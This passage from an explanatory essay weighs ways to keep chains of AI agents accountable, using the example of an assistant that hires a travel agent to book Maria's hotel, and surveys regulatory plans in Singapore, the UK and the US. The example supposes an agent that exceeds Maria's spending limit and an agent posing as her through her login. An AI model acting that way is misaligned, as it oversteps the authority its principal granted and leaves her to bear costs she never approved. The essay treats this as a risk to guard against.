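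The exemption shouldn't cover every question. "Is Maria Fernandez staying with you?" is free to ask, but answering it could help a stalker. A hotel should refuse to answer, whoever the agent says it works for, unless it knows she agreed to share this.

### Four alternatives

Each of these could do part of the job without sending information about Maria through the whole chain.

| Approach | Could it stop the €1,150 booking? | Could it help settle the extra €250? | Does it work if the agent poses as Maria? |
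|---|---|---|---|
| Identity alone | No | Helps the hotel find her | No |
| Authority check without identity | Yes, if the limit is signed | Shows that the agent exceeded the limit | No |
| Limits on the action | Yes, if Maria has to confirm | Yes, if she can cancel | Yes |
| Liability settled link by link | Only by making operators more careful | Yes, if the companies can pay | Hard to apply, because the hotel sees no operator |
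| Logs opened after harm | No | Yes, if every company kept them | Only partly, because the hotel's log shows just Maria |

**Authority checks without identity**, such as the zero-knowledge proof described earlier, work like a prepaid voucher. They handle the lost limit better than the travel rule would, but do little to help the hotel contact Maria later or recognise a guest it has banned.

**Limits on the action**, such as the fresh confirmation that Loosemore proposes, are the only measures in the table that work well when an agent uses Maria's own login. They interrupt Maria more often and leave the hotel with more cancelled rooms. Some actions can't be undone, and a confirmation helps only if she reads it.

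**Settling liability link by link** would let the hotel or Maria claim from the nearest company, which could then claim from the next. GLEIF argues that existing law can allocate responsibility and that companies mostly lack ways to prove who authorised what. UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks, is less confident because a flaw in one agent can spread errors to others and make liability hard to assign.

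*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that under agency law, an agent generally can't appoint a subagent unless the principal permits it. Maria may never have considered whether her assistant could hire a travel agent. The article also asks whether a subagent should have to disclose information only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human principal. Current practice mostly leaves that question open.

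A regulator could avoid some of these arguments by fixing the split in advance. British payment companies must already reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending money. The sender's company and the recipient's company each pay half of the reimbursement, which is capped at £85,000. Freshfields suggests that regulators might treat fraud involving agents in a similar way. If the same split applied to Maria's €250, the operators at either end of her chain would pay €125 each. The travel agent in the middle would pay nothing even if it had lost the limit, so the others would need contracts that let them recover the money from it.

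Logs opened only after harm can't stop a bad booking, but they expose the least data in ordinary use because each company keeps its own records until someone has a reason to look.

For a hotel booking, I would start with an authority check and a cap on the action, which together prevent a mistaken booking. I would then add a traceable label for the principal, mainly to help repair harm. The most useful part of the travel rule is the duty it places on intermediary companies. The first two measures also need that duty when a signed limit must pass intact through several companies.

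### Who could impose such a duty?

Financial regulators have the clearest powers, though only over the companies they supervise, and they have been discussing much the same problem. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reported that on November 16, 2026, officials on opposite sides of the world had called for financial institutions to remain accountable for the agents they deploy and to be able to tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money.

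Singapore has the most specific plans. In January 2026, its media and technology regulator, IMDA, published a governance framework for companies to apply existing principles such as accountability to agents. In July, its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), followed with Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, a framework that covers what an agent has permission to do, how to assess an action before carrying it out, and which records to keep. But according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), the MAS framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

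On November 19, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced that it would also develop a "know your agent" protocol. According to AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* (2026), the protocol will give financial institutions information on:

- who the agent is, and its origins and reliability
- whom it represents
- what authority and mandate it has.

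Each institution will then decide what the agent may do. In *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*, Tan (2026) also quotes Chia advising people not to give personal agents their login details because there is "insufficient assurance of safety".

This is the closest any regulator has come to a travel rule for agents, and it goes beyond the payment rule by including authority. It is still a plan. MAS has described an exchange between a customer's agent and a financial institution, but not what a travel agent or booking agent between them would have to pass on.

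Singapore's government is also considering identification outside finance. On November 4, member of parliament Tin Pei Ling proposed a registry where anyone could verify an agent's identity and mandate. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports that the government supported her aims but will first assess whether a national registry is needed. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's domain name system could identify agents. That might help a hotel find an agent's operator, but it wouldn't identify Maria.

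Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework that covers agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In late November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that some agent products may need FCA authorisation and that the regulator is mainly concerned with agents that start transactions, rather than those that only provide information. Authorisation would bring some operators under supervision, as the weakest premise requires. It would also create something like a threshold based on what an agent does.

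The United States is further from imposing any duty. Its standards institute, NIST, began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, and its concept paper on agent identity lists five areas to work on. Otsuka and colleagues found no implementation guidance in that paper and no federal law on AI identity. NIST isn't a regulator, so companies would have to follow its standards only if a law, a contract or another agency required it. Federal banking agencies left agentic AI out of their guidance this year, while state attorneys general want Congress to address it, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, September 2026).

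FATF could clarify how the travel rule applies when an agent sends money, but it has no authority over hotel reservations. A duty covering Maria's whole booking would need new legislation or a contract binding every operator in the chain. A card network could probably write that contract sooner than several countries could agree on a law, but the contract would cover only agents that pay through the network.
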